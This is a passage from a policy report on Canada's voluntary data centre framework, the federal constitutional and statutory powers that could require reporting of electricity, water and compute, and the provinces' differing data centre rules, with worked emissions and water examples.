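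| Method | "Recognized standards", none of them named |
| Deadline | None; companies report "over time" |
| Recipient | No public body named to receive operating data |
| Checking | Information must be verifiable, but nobody has to verify it |
| Confidentiality | An exception for commercial information, with no definition |
| Penalty | None |
| Chips, training runs and customers | Not covered |

The framework will not produce national statistics even if every signatory complies, because it has no designated recipient for disclosures and no common reporting format. One company could reasonably claim to comply by publishing monthly water volumes on its website, and another by including a yearly ratio in a report to a town council.

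### Arguments over the principles

Solomon defends the framework as a starting point. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*, the minister described it as a "tool" that local authorities can use to hold operators to account, not a new federal review process. Provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth". Solomon also told reporters it was useful for industry leaders to recognise from the start that communities have high standards.

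Municipalities have some reason to agree. Tim Tierney, president of the Federation of Canadian Municipalities, joined Solomon in announcing the framework, according to Lexpert's *Canada establishes responsible data centre development principles*. A small town negotiating with a large company can now point to a national framework the company has signed and ask for power and water figures before approving anything. This could help a council that already has bargaining power, as Nanaimo did when it agreed on water limits with a developer. It will help much less after construction, when the council has little left to withhold.

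The signatories' statements, which the government published with the principles, mostly concern investment and local benefits. Anthropic says that the framework sets "a clear standard for communities" and mentions transparency. Amazon, Bell and Cohere do not mention reporting. The companies present responsible development as compatible with rapid growth, and BUZZ HPC says explicitly that Canada doesn't have to choose between them. If they are right, the investment argument against a law is weaker, because companies that already intend to measure and report would lose little from a legal requirement to do so, and the law would also bind competitors that haven't signed.

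The Council of Canadians wants a law. Its executive director, Dru Jay, told CTV News that companies would face "no consequences at all from the federal government" if they broke their commitments, and accused Ottawa of "passing the buck". The Council also points out on its campaign page that other jurisdictions already require operators to report their water use. Solomon replied that the commitments have value even without legal force. That may be true for companies worried about their reputation, but it doesn't address companies that break their commitments or never made any.

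The group's own water estimate shows why it would benefit from better data. It claims that a 100 MW data centre uses about 2 million litres of water a day, or 730 million litres a year. At the load and PUE used in the earlier example, that is 1.3 litres per kilowatt-hour. This rate is plausible for a site that cools by evaporation all year, but probably far too high for one that does so on only a few hot days, as Microsoft says its Ontario and Quebec data centres do. Neither campaigners nor companies can establish how much water a site actually uses without meter readings.

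Environmental Defence, another campaign group, is more concerned about emissions. Its *Statement from Stephen Legault* calls the principles a "starting foundation" but asks for binding regulations to stop data centres from running on natural gas. The group estimates that 30 proposed sites in Alberta would add at least 24 megatonnes of greenhouse gases a year if developers built them all. It is doubtful that they will, given how few of the province's announced projects have reached construction. Alberta's technology minister has responded to the wider argument against gas power by saying that gas is "really the only option for the next three to five years".

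A ban on gas would not by itself reveal how much water or electricity data centres use. But Legault also points to a gap in what the public can learn before construction. Some large projects have avoided full environmental reviews, including Heartland, a project by the signatory Beacon that was exempt from federal review. Principle 4 asks developers for some of the information a review would collect, but it doesn't give the public a legal right to it.

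The Pembina Institute, an energy think tank, is more positive about the framework. In a media release about its report, *Canada has responsible data centre principles*, it recommends that provinces and territories turn the principles into practical requirements, with clear reporting and enforceable commitments. It wants each to adapt the details to its own electricity system, because a water-saving measure that makes sense in a dry region may be wasteful elsewhere.

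This approach would suit efficiency targets better than national statistics, which need the same definitions in every province. The provinces could agree on definitions, but the federal principles don't include any. MacPherson (2026) reported in *No Public Input on Ottawa’s Public Input Principles for Data Centre Development* that the government drafted the principles without direct public consultation, so communities had little chance to ask for more precise wording.

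### Is it Ottawa's job?

Minister Solomon's most direct explanation for the lack of federal rules is that the provinces are in charge of electricity. In June he told the Commons committee that provincial regulators, not the federal government, allocate power. He took the same position before a Senate committee on 22 October 2026, according to Global News' *Ottawa ‘not responsible’ for regulating AI data centre power use*.

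Provinces decide who gets power. Ontario, Alberta, Quebec and British Columbia each have their own rules on matters such as grid access and power costs (Friesen, *Four provinces set different rules for data centres*, 2026). In November Alberta proposed another law, Bill 42, which would tighten water and environmental rules for large data centres (Water Tech Online, *Alberta proposes new restrictions on data centers*, 2026). Water is also mainly a provincial matter, which makes a national rule harder to coordinate.

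But Guglielmin had asked about disclosure, and Solomon's answer was about allocating electricity. A government can ask a company how much electricity it used without deciding how much it may have. Ottawa already collects emissions data from data centres that burn a lot of fuel, and the Canada Energy Regulator publishes estimates of how many data centres the country has. Provincial control of the grid also does little to explain why Canada has no compute reporting, because those reports would concern chips, AI developers and their customers. StrategyCorp notes that data sovereignty and governance have been federal matters.

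Jurisdiction is therefore a good reason for Ottawa to leave grid connections and power prices to the provinces, but a much weaker reason not to collect information. Whether Parliament can legally make every data centre report is a separate question, which Solomon did not address in his answers.

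## Which federal powers could support a rule

The federal government can already make data centres report some data under existing Acts. The environment minister can order operators to provide data on pollution and related activities, and Statistics Canada can make them answer a survey on energy and water. The government would probably need a new Act for a permanent rule under which each site's electricity and water use is published, and almost certainly for one requiring reports on training runs and cloud customers.

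### What each level of government controls

The Constitution Act, 1867 lists the subjects on which Parliament and the provincial legislatures can make laws. The provinces can legislate on electricity generation, natural resources, property and local works, so they control most of what a data centre needs, including land, power and usually water. Parliament can legislate on statistics, criminal law, and trade and commerce. It can also pass laws for the "peace, order and good government" of Canada, which lets it act on a few matters of national concern.

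The Constitution does not list the environment as either a federal or a provincial power. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Reference re Impact Assessment Act* (2023) that both levels of government can regulate different aspects of the same project. A province can decide whether to allow a mine, for example, while Ottawa protects the fish in the river beside it. Provincial control of electricity therefore doesn't by itself prevent Parliament from regulating data centres.

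When someone challenges a federal law, a court works out the law's main subject from its purpose and effects, then checks whether Parliament has power over that subject. Incidental effects on provincial matters don't make the law invalid. The validity of a reporting law would therefore depend on why the federal government wanted the data and how it used them.

The federal power over statistics is the safest basis for a law that only collects figures and publishes totals. If the law also named each site and aimed to make operators use less water, a province could argue that it was really about managing a local industry.

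Parliament can use its criminal law power to prohibit harmful conduct and attach penalties. In 1997 the Supreme Court relied on this power to uphold federal controls on toxic substances. It is a good basis for requiring data centres to report pollutants, but a weaker one for requiring them to report electricity use, which does no harm in itself.

The trade power lets Parliament regulate trade across borders and trade that concerns the country as a whole, but not the daily business of one industry. In 2011 the Supreme Court rejected a proposed federal securities law for that reason. But it accepted that some parts, including national data collection, had a genuinely national purpose. This helps the case for data centre reporting, although the data in that case concerned risks to the whole financial system. Ottawa would have to show that data centres raise a problem of similar scope.

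### Where the Supreme Court has drawn the limits

In *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021), six of nine judges upheld the federal carbon price as a matter of national concern, because global warming causes harm beyond any one province. They stressed that courts apply the national concern doctrine rarely and within strict limits. They also warned that other kinds of greenhouse gas rules, such as building codes and rules on home heating, would fall outside the matter they had recognised. Ottawa therefore can't rely on this opinion to set efficiency standards for data centres, and the opinion gives little support to a general duty to report electricity use.

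The 2023 opinion went against Ottawa by five judges to two. The Impact Assessment Act allowed federal ministers to block a major project because of its overall effects, including its greenhouse gas emissions, even when a province was mainly responsible for regulating the project. The majority held that federal decisions must focus on federal matters, such as fisheries.

But the majority treated gathering information differently from making decisions. The judges wrote that the federal government can regulate only activities and effects within its jurisdiction, but "is not similarly limited in its information gathering and assessment". They thought studying only a project's federal effects would be artificial, because environmental effects are connected.

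This is the best legal answer to the claim that provincial control of electricity prevents Ottawa from collecting data, but it is incomplete because the judges were describing assessments that lead to a federal decision. They did not say that Parliament can demand any information from any company, and they repeated an older warning that a federal assessment could become a "constitutional Trojan horse" for inquiries into provincial matters. A reporting law would still need its own federal purpose. If it had one, its questions could probably cover some matters that the provinces regulate.

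For compute reporting, Ottawa could argue that the risks from a dangerous AI model are a national concern, because one province's failure to collect reports could endanger people in all the others. No court has considered this argument. The majority in the 2023 decision criticised Ottawa for offering no evidence to support a new matter of national concern, so the government would need to prove that the risk exists and that the provinces cannot deal with it.

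### Environmental reporting notices

The strongest existing tool is section 46 of the *Canadian Environmental Protection Act, 1999*. It allows the environment minister to publish a notice ordering "any person described in the notice" to provide information. The minister can do this to build an inventory of data or report on the state of the environment, among other purposes. The section's list of subjects, which is not exhaustive, includes toxic substances, fuels that contribute significantly to air pollution and, since 2023, "activities that may contribute to pollution".

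The minister could certainly ask data centre operators about generator fuel, exhaust and leaks of harmful gases. Asking about electricity use is arguable. The argument is stronger in Alberta, where much of the power comes from gas and using it contributes fairly directly to pollution, than in Quebec, which runs almost entirely on hydroelectricity. Asking about water volumes is also arguable, because large withdrawals affect the state of the environment but most of the listed subjects concern pollution, not scarcity. Questions about training runs or customers would be hard to justify.

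The power applies to anyone who has the information or could reasonably be expected to have access to it. A notice could therefore require a colocation operator to report its meter readings and its tenants to report on their own equipment. The minister can also agree with a province that companies will file with only one of the two governments.

Compliance with a notice is compulsory. According to the government's *Guidelines for the use of information gathering authorities*, people who provide false information can face fines or imprisonment, and each day an offence continues may count as a separate offence. The main weakness is that a notice can last no more than three years, so a later minister could end the reporting by not issuing another one.

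Ottawa already uses section 46 to collect greenhouse gas data. Under the *Notice with respect to reporting of greenhouse gases (GHGs)* (2023), published in the Canada Gazette, operators in any industry must report if their facility emits at least 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. This unit measures other gases by the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect. The *Notice amending the Notice with respect to reporting of greenhouse gases (GHGs)* (2025) extends the requirement to cover 2026, with reports due by 1 June 2027.

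The environment department plans to publish each facility's totals by gas and type of source. Companies can ask for confidentiality on grounds set out in the Act, but the minister can sometimes disclose the information anyway. The federal government therefore already has a working system for publishing data on named sites.

### Why gas-powered sites report and grid-powered sites don't

The notice covers only gases released at the facility. Emissions from a power station that supplies a data centre are counted as the power station's, however much of its electricity the data centre uses.

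The 100 MW site from earlier in the report uses about 701 GWh a year. If it runs on grid power, its main direct emissions come from testing its diesel generators. We assume that they run at full power for 20 hours a year and emit 0.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If the same site made all its own power from gas, at 0.5 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 350,000 tonnes a year, far more than the generator tests.

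| | Grid-powered site | Gas-powered site |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 701 GWh | 701 GWh |
| Electricity generated on site | 2 GWh | 701 GWh |
| Direct emissions | 1,400 tonnes | 350,000 tonnes |
| Share of the 10,000-tonne threshold | 14% | 3,500% |
| Must report | No | Yes |

The grid-powered site would have to run its generators at full power for about six days in a year to reach the threshold. The gas-powered site would pass it in under two weeks, and even a gas-powered site averaging 2.3 MW would have to report. Yet the grid-powered site may cause nearly as much pollution. If its grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, power stations release about 280,000 tonnes a year to supply it.

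A greenhouse gas report doesn't include a site's electricity or water use. An outsider could estimate a gas-powered site's electricity use from its emissions and type of turbine, but there would be no report to start from for a grid-powered site.

Gas leaks could occasionally push a grid-powered site over the greenhouse gas threshold. McCarthy Tétrault's *Full Steam Ahead* (2026), a law firm's guide to environmental rules for data centres, notes that high-voltage equipment may contain sulphur hexafluoride. The federal notice counts a tonne of this gas as 23,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a leak of about 430 kilograms would be enough. The National Pollutant Release Inventory, which also relies on section 46, covers other pollutants, with separate thresholds. The threshold for nitrogen oxides is 20 tonnes a year, which a site with many diesel generators could reach while staying far below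 the greenhouse gas threshold.

The greenhouse gas notice treats buildings and equipment as one facility if the same person owns or operates them and they function as a single site. If an energy company owns the gas plant beside a data centre, the public may therefore see the plant's emissions listed under that company's name, with nothing to connect them to the data centre.

Lowering the threshold would be a clumsy way to bring in grid-powered sites. A change to the threshold in 2017 increased the number of reporting facilities from 616 to 1,710, according to the Government of Canada's overview of the 2024 data. A threshold low enough to cover 1,400 tonnes of generator exhaust would bring in many more facilities unrelated to computing. The minister could instead define data centres by their IT load and require them to report regardless of their emissions. The current notice already has a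 similar requirement for facilities that capture or store carbon dioxide, which must report regardless of size.

### Compulsory surveys

The *Statistics Act* (1985) is broader than environmental law and allows Statistics Canada to collect information on commercial, industrial, financial, social and economic activities. The responsible minister can direct the Chief Statistician on which statistical programmes to run, and the Chief Statistician can make a survey mandatory. Statistics Canada could survey data centre operators about their electricity use, on-site generation, water use and floor space, and cloud providers about how many accelerators they have installed.

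Statistics Canada already asks firms, in its Industrial Consumption of Energy survey, what types of energy they use, how much they consume and how much electricity they generate. It could adapt these questions for data centres without new legislation.

The drawback is that section 17 of the *Statistics Act* generally prevents the agency from disclosing information that identifies a respondent. It could publish national totals, and provincial totals where there are enough operators to hide each one's figures, but usually not the water use of a named site. An AI safety regulator also could not use the survey to find out which company had built a particular cluster.

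There are exceptions. Statistics Canada can release lists of businesses with their names, addresses, services and approximate numbers of employees, so it could at least publish an official list of data centres and settle the dispute over how many there are. It can also release information on carriers and public utilities. Most data centres are probably neither, though a site that sells power from its own plant might count as a utility.

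Provinces may be able to see company data that the public cannot. Statistics Canada shares companies' responses to its *Annual Electricity Supply and Disposition Survey* with several provincial ministries, including Newfoundland and Labrador's energy ministry, though companies can object. A similar data-sharing agreement for data centres could help grid planners.

Funding may be a bigger obstacle than law. Statistics Canada is ending its Biennial Industrial Water Survey, according to ES&E Magazine's *Statistics Canada to discontinue key water surveys amid spending cuts*. The agency says one aim of the cuts is to avoid duplicating data it can get elsewhere, but there is no other national source for data centre water use.

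### Energy, impact assessment and cyber security laws

The federal Energy Efficiency Act mainly sets standards for products that companies import or ship between provinces, such as cooling equipment. It also provides for collecting data on energy use, but the federal government would probably have to write new regulations to apply that provision to data centres. The Act would not be a suitable basis for collecting data on water or customers.

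The Clean Electricity Regulations, which limit emissions from power plants, would not cover every site either. According to the Canadian Climate Institute's *Canada's AI and electricity strategies can—and should—be mutually reinforcing*, they don't apply to new generation without a grid connection, and an agreement between Ottawa and Alberta has put them on hold. The institute, a climate policy research group, proposes a national reporting standard for AI data centres, covering their emissions, the source of their electricity and any power they generate behind the meter. It considers the standard cheap and useful, partly because governments can't enforce conditions on clean power without such data.

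Impact assessment can produce detailed forecasts for a new project, including its emissions and effects on water. But McCarthy Tétrault notes that a data centre on its own does not trigger a federal assessment. One may be needed if the project is on federal land, if it comes with major transmission lines or large water works, or if the government designates it for review.

Cabinet could add large data centres to the list of projects by regulation. The 2023 opinion allows the list to include projects that provinces mainly regulate, but Ottawa can require a full assessment only if a project may harm something within federal jurisdiction. A dry-cooled campus on private land far from any fish habitat might not qualify, even if it burned a lot of gas. Assessments also come before construction, so the few hundred existing sites would not be assessed. Ottawa can require a project to monitor its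 effects only as a condition of approving it.

Bill C-8, the federal cyber security bill, received royal assent on 15 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act (Bill C-8)*. Its telecommunications provisions took effect immediately, but most duties in its new Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act await cabinet orders and regulations, as the law firm Osler explains in *Canada's Bill C-8* (2026).

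The new Act applies to operators that the government designates in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport. Data centres are not a separate category. A bank or telephone company that keeps critical systems in a data centre may have to protect them and report serious incidents, but that does not make every data centre operator subject to the law. Even a designated operator would report on security, not on electricity, water or training runs, so the Act is of little use for either kind of reporting this reference covers.

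The table compares what Ottawa could do with each law.

| Law | What Ottawa could collect | From whom | Publication for named sites | New Act needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian Environmental Protection Act | Emissions and fuel; arguably electricity and water | Operators, tenants or others with the data | Yes, subject to confidentiality requests | No, but notices expire |
| Statistics Act | Energy, water, equipment and business activity | Operators and cloud providers | Generally no, apart from basic directory details | No |
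| Energy Efficiency Act | Product efficiency and some energy data | Mainly makers and importers | Uncertain | Probably not, but new regulations |
| Impact Assessment Act | Forecasts and monitoring of a project's effects | Developers of selected new projects | Yes, for most assessment documents | No, but few sites would qualify |
| Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act | Security plans and incidents | Designated operators in four sectors | Generally no | Yes, for energy, water or compute reporting |

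### Conditions on public money

Ottawa has already asked for some of this information from companies seeking federal support. From 15 January to 15 February 2026, the federal innovation department invited proposals for sovereign AI data centres larger than 100 MW. Its call, *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres* (2026), listed energy, performance, ownership and project costs among the criteria.

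According to Torys' *Canada promotes investment in sovereign, large‑scale AI data centres* (2026), the application form required applicants to state their electricity and water requirements, whether they would use grid power and what they had done to secure it. They also had to describe the facility's size, GPUs and network capacity, and say who would own and control the project. The form therefore covered much of facility reporting and a little of compute reporting. It did not cover training runs, which a developer could not list years before a site opened.

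The department said it could share the forms with federal agencies, provinces and municipalities. It did not promise to publish them. Members of the public can request them under the Access to Information Act, but the Act protects many kinds of confidential business information.

The forms contain forecasts, but the call did not require successful applicants to report actual use after opening. Selected companies would first sign a memorandum of understanding with the government, which Torys describes as non-binding. A reporting duty would have to come later, in a binding agreement for a grant, loan or purchase of computing power. That agreement could require the company to report its annual electricity and water use in the same units as its application, so officials could compare the results with the forecasts. It could also require publication and include the company's consent to it.

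Disclosure conditions on federal funding carry less constitutional risk because a company can refuse the money. In 2023 the Supreme Court said little about the limits of the federal spending power, noting that they would probably depend on the facts of a particular case. Requiring a company to report on a project Ottawa is paying for would be much easier to defend than using funding conditions to try to control a province's electricity system.

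The number of sites these conditions could reach depends on the kind of support. Torys reports that the 2025 budget set aside about $926 million over five years for public AI infrastructure. It also cites the investment firm Brookfield's estimate that a very large data centre costs about $10 million per megawatt to build, plus more than $30 million per megawatt for computing equipment. At those prices, the entire sum would pay for at most 23 MW. Ottawa could support more capacity by covering only part of each project's cost, and tax credits would reach more developers. The Canadian Climate Institute wants Ottawa to tie investment tax credits and Canada Infrastructure Bank financing to commitments on clean power and flexible demand. The government could also make annual reporting a condition of that support.

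## What the provinces require

Provincial governments and utilities already receive much of the information a national reporting rule would require, because they control grid connections, water licences and most other approvals. But they collect most of it before a site opens, so it is largely forecasts, and they publish little about individual sites. Alberta has the most detailed requirements. Ontario, Saskatchewan and New Brunswick released data centre frameworks only in August and September 2026, and these leave many details undecided.

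### Connecting to Alberta's grid

To connect a data centre to Alberta's high-voltage transmission system, a developer applies to AESO, the provincial grid operator, and completes a questionnaire about the site's electrical design. *Guide to AESO Connection Requirements for Transmission-Connected Data Centres* (Safari, Hajian and colleagues, 2026) lists the main items and when each is due.

| Stage of application | What the developer provides |
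|---|---|
| 0 | Full development plan, including the timing of expansions, on-site generation and seasonal changes in demand |
| 1 | Electrical diagrams, the number and capacity of on-site generators, and how long backup power can last |
| 2 | Battery systems, the capacity of the cooling equipment, and which equipment has backup |
| 3 | Typical load profile, PUE, temperature sensitivity, and procedures for starting up and shutting down |

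A load profile shows how demand rises and falls over the day, the week and the seasons. To measure temperature sensitivity, the developer averages the load within each one-degree band of outdoor temperature. These averages show how much more electricity the site uses on a hot day.

AESO could use a site's load profile to estimate its electricity use, and its PUE to estimate how much of that electricity reaches the computers. The load profile covers only power at the grid connection, so AESO would have to add any electricity the site generates and uses itself. The main items do not cover water use, customers or the number of accelerators.

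Once the site is running, AESO may ask for its actual load profile and PUE, and the owner has 30 days to provide them. The owner must also tell AESO about changes that could affect the grid and file a new request at least 100 days before making them. AESO can compare forecasts with actual figures, but the guide does not require a yearly report. These requirements are meant to keep AESO's models of the grid accurate, which may not require figures from every site every year.

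The guide applies to data centres of any size that connect to the transmission system. Smaller sites often connect to a local distribution network instead, and AESO expects the local utility to tell it about any that could affect the wider system.

It is unclear whether the questionnaire is mandatory. AESO's *Large Load Projects* page still describes the data centre information requirements as "proposed but not mandatory", while Safari and colleagues write that developers will have to complete the questionnaire. A developer that needs a connection has little reason to refuse. The public project list gives names, sizes and stages, but not the questionnaire answers.

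### Bill 8 and the levy

Bill 8, the Utilities Statutes Amendment Act, 2025, gave the Alberta government wide powers over how data centres connect to the grid. According to BLG's *Data centre regulation in Alberta*, the utilities minister can now divide data centres into classes, make them reduce their load and exempt them from parts of the province's electricity law.

The government issued the Data Centre Regulation under these powers on 9 June 2026. It covers "large" data centres, meaning those of 75 MW or more unless AESO chooses another threshold. *Connecting Data Centres to the Grid* (Slipp, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for such a site to connect. A "tethered" data centre has dedicated generation that can meet its maximum demand. A "bridged" one can rely on the grid for up to three years while it arranges its own supply. Bridged sites can have at most 1,600 MW in total,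 and AESO must deal with tethered projects first.

Developers therefore have to provide evidence about their generation as well as their demand. AESO can also require proof that they control the site and have permits, financing and zoning approval, according to the law firm Lawson Lundell. These requirements should make the queue a better guide to what developers will build. AESO can treat neighbouring data centres as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by dividing a campus into several projects. But the criteria apply to getting a connection and do not show how much electricity a site later uses.

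Alberta's new levy may produce an ongoing record for the largest sites. From 31 December 2026, grid-connected data centres drawing 75 MW or more will pay a 2% levy on their computer hardware, according to BLG. The rate is 1% for connected sites that generate their own power, and off-grid sites pay nothing. Companies can deduct the full levy from their Alberta corporate income tax.

A company will have to value its hardware to calculate the levy. At the $30 million per megawatt given earlier, a 100 MW site would hold about $3 billion of equipment and owe $60 million. The tax authority could therefore end up with better information about computing equipment than any other provincial body. An AI safety regulator could not easily use that information, because tax records are confidential and a dollar value does not show how many accelerators a site has or who uses them. Off-grid sites may not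 have to file anything for the levy, and grid statistics miss them too.

### Water and environmental approvals in Alberta

Alberta's environment department regulates parts of a data centre, such as its generators and water supply, but not the data centre as a whole. The Government of Alberta's fact sheet *Data Centres in Alberta* (2026) tells developers to be ready to provide information on their cooling technology, water demand, water source, generation equipment and expected emissions.

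A site that takes water directly from a river or well needs a provincial licence. In southern Alberta, where the province no longer issues new surface-water allocations, a developer may have to buy one from an existing licence holder. If the site uses municipal water, the department checks that the municipality has a large enough allocation and has agreed to supply the site. The site then has no licence of its own, the problem noted earlier at Wonder Valley, so the Environmental Law Centre wants each data centre to hold one.

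Developers need an environmental approval for larger fuel-burning power plants and for backup systems of more than 50 MW. These approvals can include monitoring and reporting conditions that would continue after the site opens. A 100 MW site with generators for its full load would need an approval, but a 40 MW site that buys its power from the grid might not.

Emissions rules have a similar gap. Facilities that emit at least 100,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year must take part in Alberta's carbon pricing system, according to the Environmental Law Centre. The gas-powered 100 MW site described earlier would easily exceed that threshold, but the same site on grid power would fall far below it.

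Alberta's list of projects that must have a full environmental impact assessment does not include data centres or gas-fired power plants of any size. Such an assessment would gather a project's expected effects in one place. A provincial official can still order one, but decided not to for Wonder Valley or for the Synapse project in Olds, which planned 1.4 gigawatts of gas power.

The government argues that a project without an assessment still needs detailed reviews under other laws, and that the technologies are well understood. This reasonably answers the claim that nobody checks these projects, but it is a less convincing reply to the Environmental Law Centre's complaint about missing data, because separate permits do not give the public a single account of a site's power, water and emissions.

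Residents can also learn about a project through the Alberta Utilities Commission (AUC), which approves power plants. About 680 residents gained the right to take part in the Olds case, and the commission eventually rejected the application. But a data centre that buys all its power from the grid has no power plant for the commission to review. The law firm MLT Aikins also suggests that developers consider putting their power plants in a separate company. If they do, the plant's filings may not be in the data centre operator's name.

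### What Bill 42 promised and what it contains

Alberta introduced Bill 42 on 18 November 2026 and passed it on 1 December. Its data centre provisions take effect only when the government proclaims them. Ministers presented the bill as a response to public concern about homes, farmland, water and electricity costs. Technology minister Nate Glubish said the bill would assure communities like Olds that such a project "can never happen in their backyard" (Ekelund, 2026, *Province says new data centre policies will address Albertans' concern*).

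MacPherson (2026) reported in *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill* that most of the specific protections are not in the bill. The table compares promises in the Government of Alberta's *New restrictions on data centres* (2026) with what was still undecided. It also draws on Calgary Dispatch's *Alberta proposes 600-metre buffer for large data centres* (2026) and *Alberta passes data centre bill as debate over electricity costs continues* (2026), which was published after the final vote.

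| Promise | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|
| The AUC becomes the main regulator of sites of 10 MW or more | Regulations will set the size |
| No large data centre within 600 metres of a home | The distance depends on regulations, and municipalities can seek a different one |
| Limits on building on high-quality farmland | The bill provides a framework for future restrictions |
| Cooling water use "close to zero" | Regulations and commission rules will define the standard |
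| Excess heat available for homes, farms or industry | Regulations and commission rules will define the requirement |
| Developers pay for their own power infrastructure | The bill creates a new designation, but the effect depends on later rules and decisions |

The government said from the start that some restrictions would come through "supporting regulations". Leaving technical details to regulation is normal, and it lets officials adjust a water standard as cooling improves. But it also lets a future government weaken the 600-metre rule without a vote in the legislature, so Glubish's assurance is stronger than the bill. Changing the higher maximum fine for serious contamination, $6 million for corporations, may require a vote, because the government described it as an amendment to the law.

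None of the promises would make operators publish their energy or water use. But the commission can't enforce a water standard without knowing how much water each site uses, so its rules could easily require yearly meter readings and make them public.

The commission would also need to define "close to zero". The 100 MW example site would use about 56 million litres a year at 0.1 litres per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, and less than 6 million at 0.01 litres. An operator could describe either figure as close to zero compared with the 1.01 billion litres it would use at the older industry average.

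Who would have to comply is also uncertain. Some projects could be exempt from the siting rules if they have reached a certain stage of construction or operation, which the government has yet to define. Heather Sweet, the opposition's agriculture critic, questioned whether the framework would prevent several smaller projects from raising electricity costs for existing customers. Smaller projects could also avoid reporting unless the regulations let the commission count neighbouring sites together. Five neighbouring 9 MW sites could use as much power as a 45 MW campus, but each would fall below the planned threshold.

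Bill 42 also moves authority over approvals from municipalities to the province, according to MacPherson. This could make reviews more consistent, but a council that no longer decides on a project will find it harder to do as Nanaimo did and bargain for water limits and figures. Calgary's council voted to work on its own data centre rules the day before the province introduced the bill.

### Ontario and Quebec

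Ontario's grid operator, the Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO), assesses how a new data centre would affect the power system. According to Slipp and colleagues, the IESO's technical requirements cover all transmission-connected data centres. They also cover those above 10 MW on local distribution networks, which Alberta's requirements do not. Developers must submit electrical diagrams and a development plan showing how quickly demand will grow.

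Ontario also wants to choose which large data centres can connect to the grid. Its draft Data Centre Playbook, released on 13 August 2026, proposes one assessment of the grid connection and its costs, and another of jobs, investment, control over sensitive data, and benefits to local communities (McCarthy Tétrault, *Ontario Launches Data Centre Playbook*, 2026). The province also intends to approve only projects that use technology to limit their effects, such as cooling systems that need little or no fresh water.

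The draft doesn't state how large a data centre must be to need this approval, though the government had suggested 50 MW in 2025. The province planned to publish a final version in the fall. The assessments take place before connection, so they would show what a developer expects to build and how many jobs it hopes to create, but not whether either forecast was right.

A proposed electricity rate may be more useful for statistics than the assessments. Ontario wants to put new data centres above 1 MW in their own rate class. To bill them, utilities would have to identify each one and record how much grid power it uses, so they could easily calculate a total. That total would leave out existing data centres, which would stay in their current classes.

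Quebec reviews much smaller projects than Alberta's 75 MW rules cover. Since 2023, data centres that draw more than 5 MW have needed a minister's authorisation, according to BetaKit's *Here's how every Canadian province and territory is governing data centres*. In 2025, Bill 69 expanded provincial control over electricity for large projects. Officials can examine each project when deciding whether to authorise its access to power, but the authorisation is not a yearly report.

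Quebec also has a special data centre rate of about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly double what other large customers pay. Google and a group of data centre companies are among those challenging it in court and before the province's energy regulator. They argue that the government exceeded its powers when it told the regulator to consider separate prices for data centres and cryptocurrency firms. If the challenge succeeds, Quebec could lose a convenient way to track the industry's electricity use through billing.

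### Other provinces

British Columbia requires data centre developers, but not mining or forestry companies, to compete for power. Slipp and colleagues say up to 400 MW is on offer. BetaKit reports that the province judges bids on price and data sovereignty, meaning Canadian control over the data. Bidders have good reason to keep their prices secret, but the province could use supply contracts to require winners to report their electricity and water use.

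Saskatchewan's framework, announced in late August, sets six principles for choosing projects and promises a single place to apply. Developers will have to show who owns the project, what experience they have, how they will use local workers and where their power will come from. The province had more than 30 applications when it released the framework.

BetaKit describes Canadian ownership as a requirement in Saskatchewan, but the law firm Blakes notes that the framework refers to "preferred partners". Blakes also says it is unclear whether the ownership principle covers landlords or tenants. If it covered only landlords, a Canadian company could own the building while a foreign customer owned every chip inside, and the province might not learn about the customer. The framework does not change the rules on environmental assessment.

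New Brunswick released its framework for comment on 1 September, while a 390 MW project near Saint John was causing controversy. The province plans to assess jobs and other economic benefits, and expects developers to pay any extra utility costs, limit environmental damage, and consult local governments and Indigenous communities.

Manitoba discourages large data centres. Under Bill 20, Manitoba Hydro can put them in a separate customer category and restrict their power at peak times. Under Bill 39, they can be charged up to double what standard industrial customers pay. Cabinet can also veto large projects, and it stopped one in Île-des-Chênes in 2026. To apply the peak restrictions, Manitoba Hydro will need to know how much power each operating site is using, but the restrictions do not require it to publish the figures.

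Nova Scotia, Prince Edward Island, Newfoundland and Labrador, and the territories have no separate data centre policy.

### Why the provincial figures can't be added together

The table lists the main requirements in each province. Residents can sometimes get more through access-to-information requests.

| Province | What developers file, and with whom | Size | What the public routinely sees | After the site opens |
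|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta: grid | Electrical design, demand and generation plans, with AESO | Any transmission-connected site; extra rules from 75 MW | Project names, sizes and stages | Actual load and PUE if AESO asks; notice of changes |
| Alberta: levy | Tax filings on computer hardware | Grid-connected sites of 75 MW or more | Nothing about individual sites | Tax filings |
| Alberta: environment | Water demand, generators and emissions, with the environment department | Depends on equipment and water source | Public notice of applications | Conditions in some approvals; emissions rules for large emitters |
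| Alberta: Bill 42 | Depends on future rules; the AUC will be the main regulator | 10 MW planned | Depends on future rules | Depends on future rules |
| Ontario | Electrical design and growth plans, with the IESO; expected benefits under the draft Playbook | Any transmission-connected site; above 10 MW on local networks | Mostly queue totals and announcements | Separate billing proposed for new sites above 1 MW |
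| Quebec | Application for a minister's authorisation | Above 5 MW | Mostly announcements | Billing at a special rate |
| British Columbia | Competitive bid for power | Up to 400 MW across all winners | Mostly announcements | Depends on supply contracts |
| Saskatchewan | Ownership, experience, jobs and power supply, with a central office | No minimum announced | Number of applications | No reporting duty in the framework |
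| New Brunswick | Economic benefits, environmental effects and consultation, with provincial departments | No minimum announced | Mostly announcements | No reporting duty in the framework |
| Manitoba | Large projects need to avoid a cabinet veto | Case by case | Mostly announcements | Possible peak restrictions and extra charges |

Most of these duties apply while a developer is seeking approval. The main exceptions are Alberta's powers to request data, conditions in environmental approvals, taxes and electricity billing. Those give officials some information about operating sites, but they were not designed to produce public statistics.

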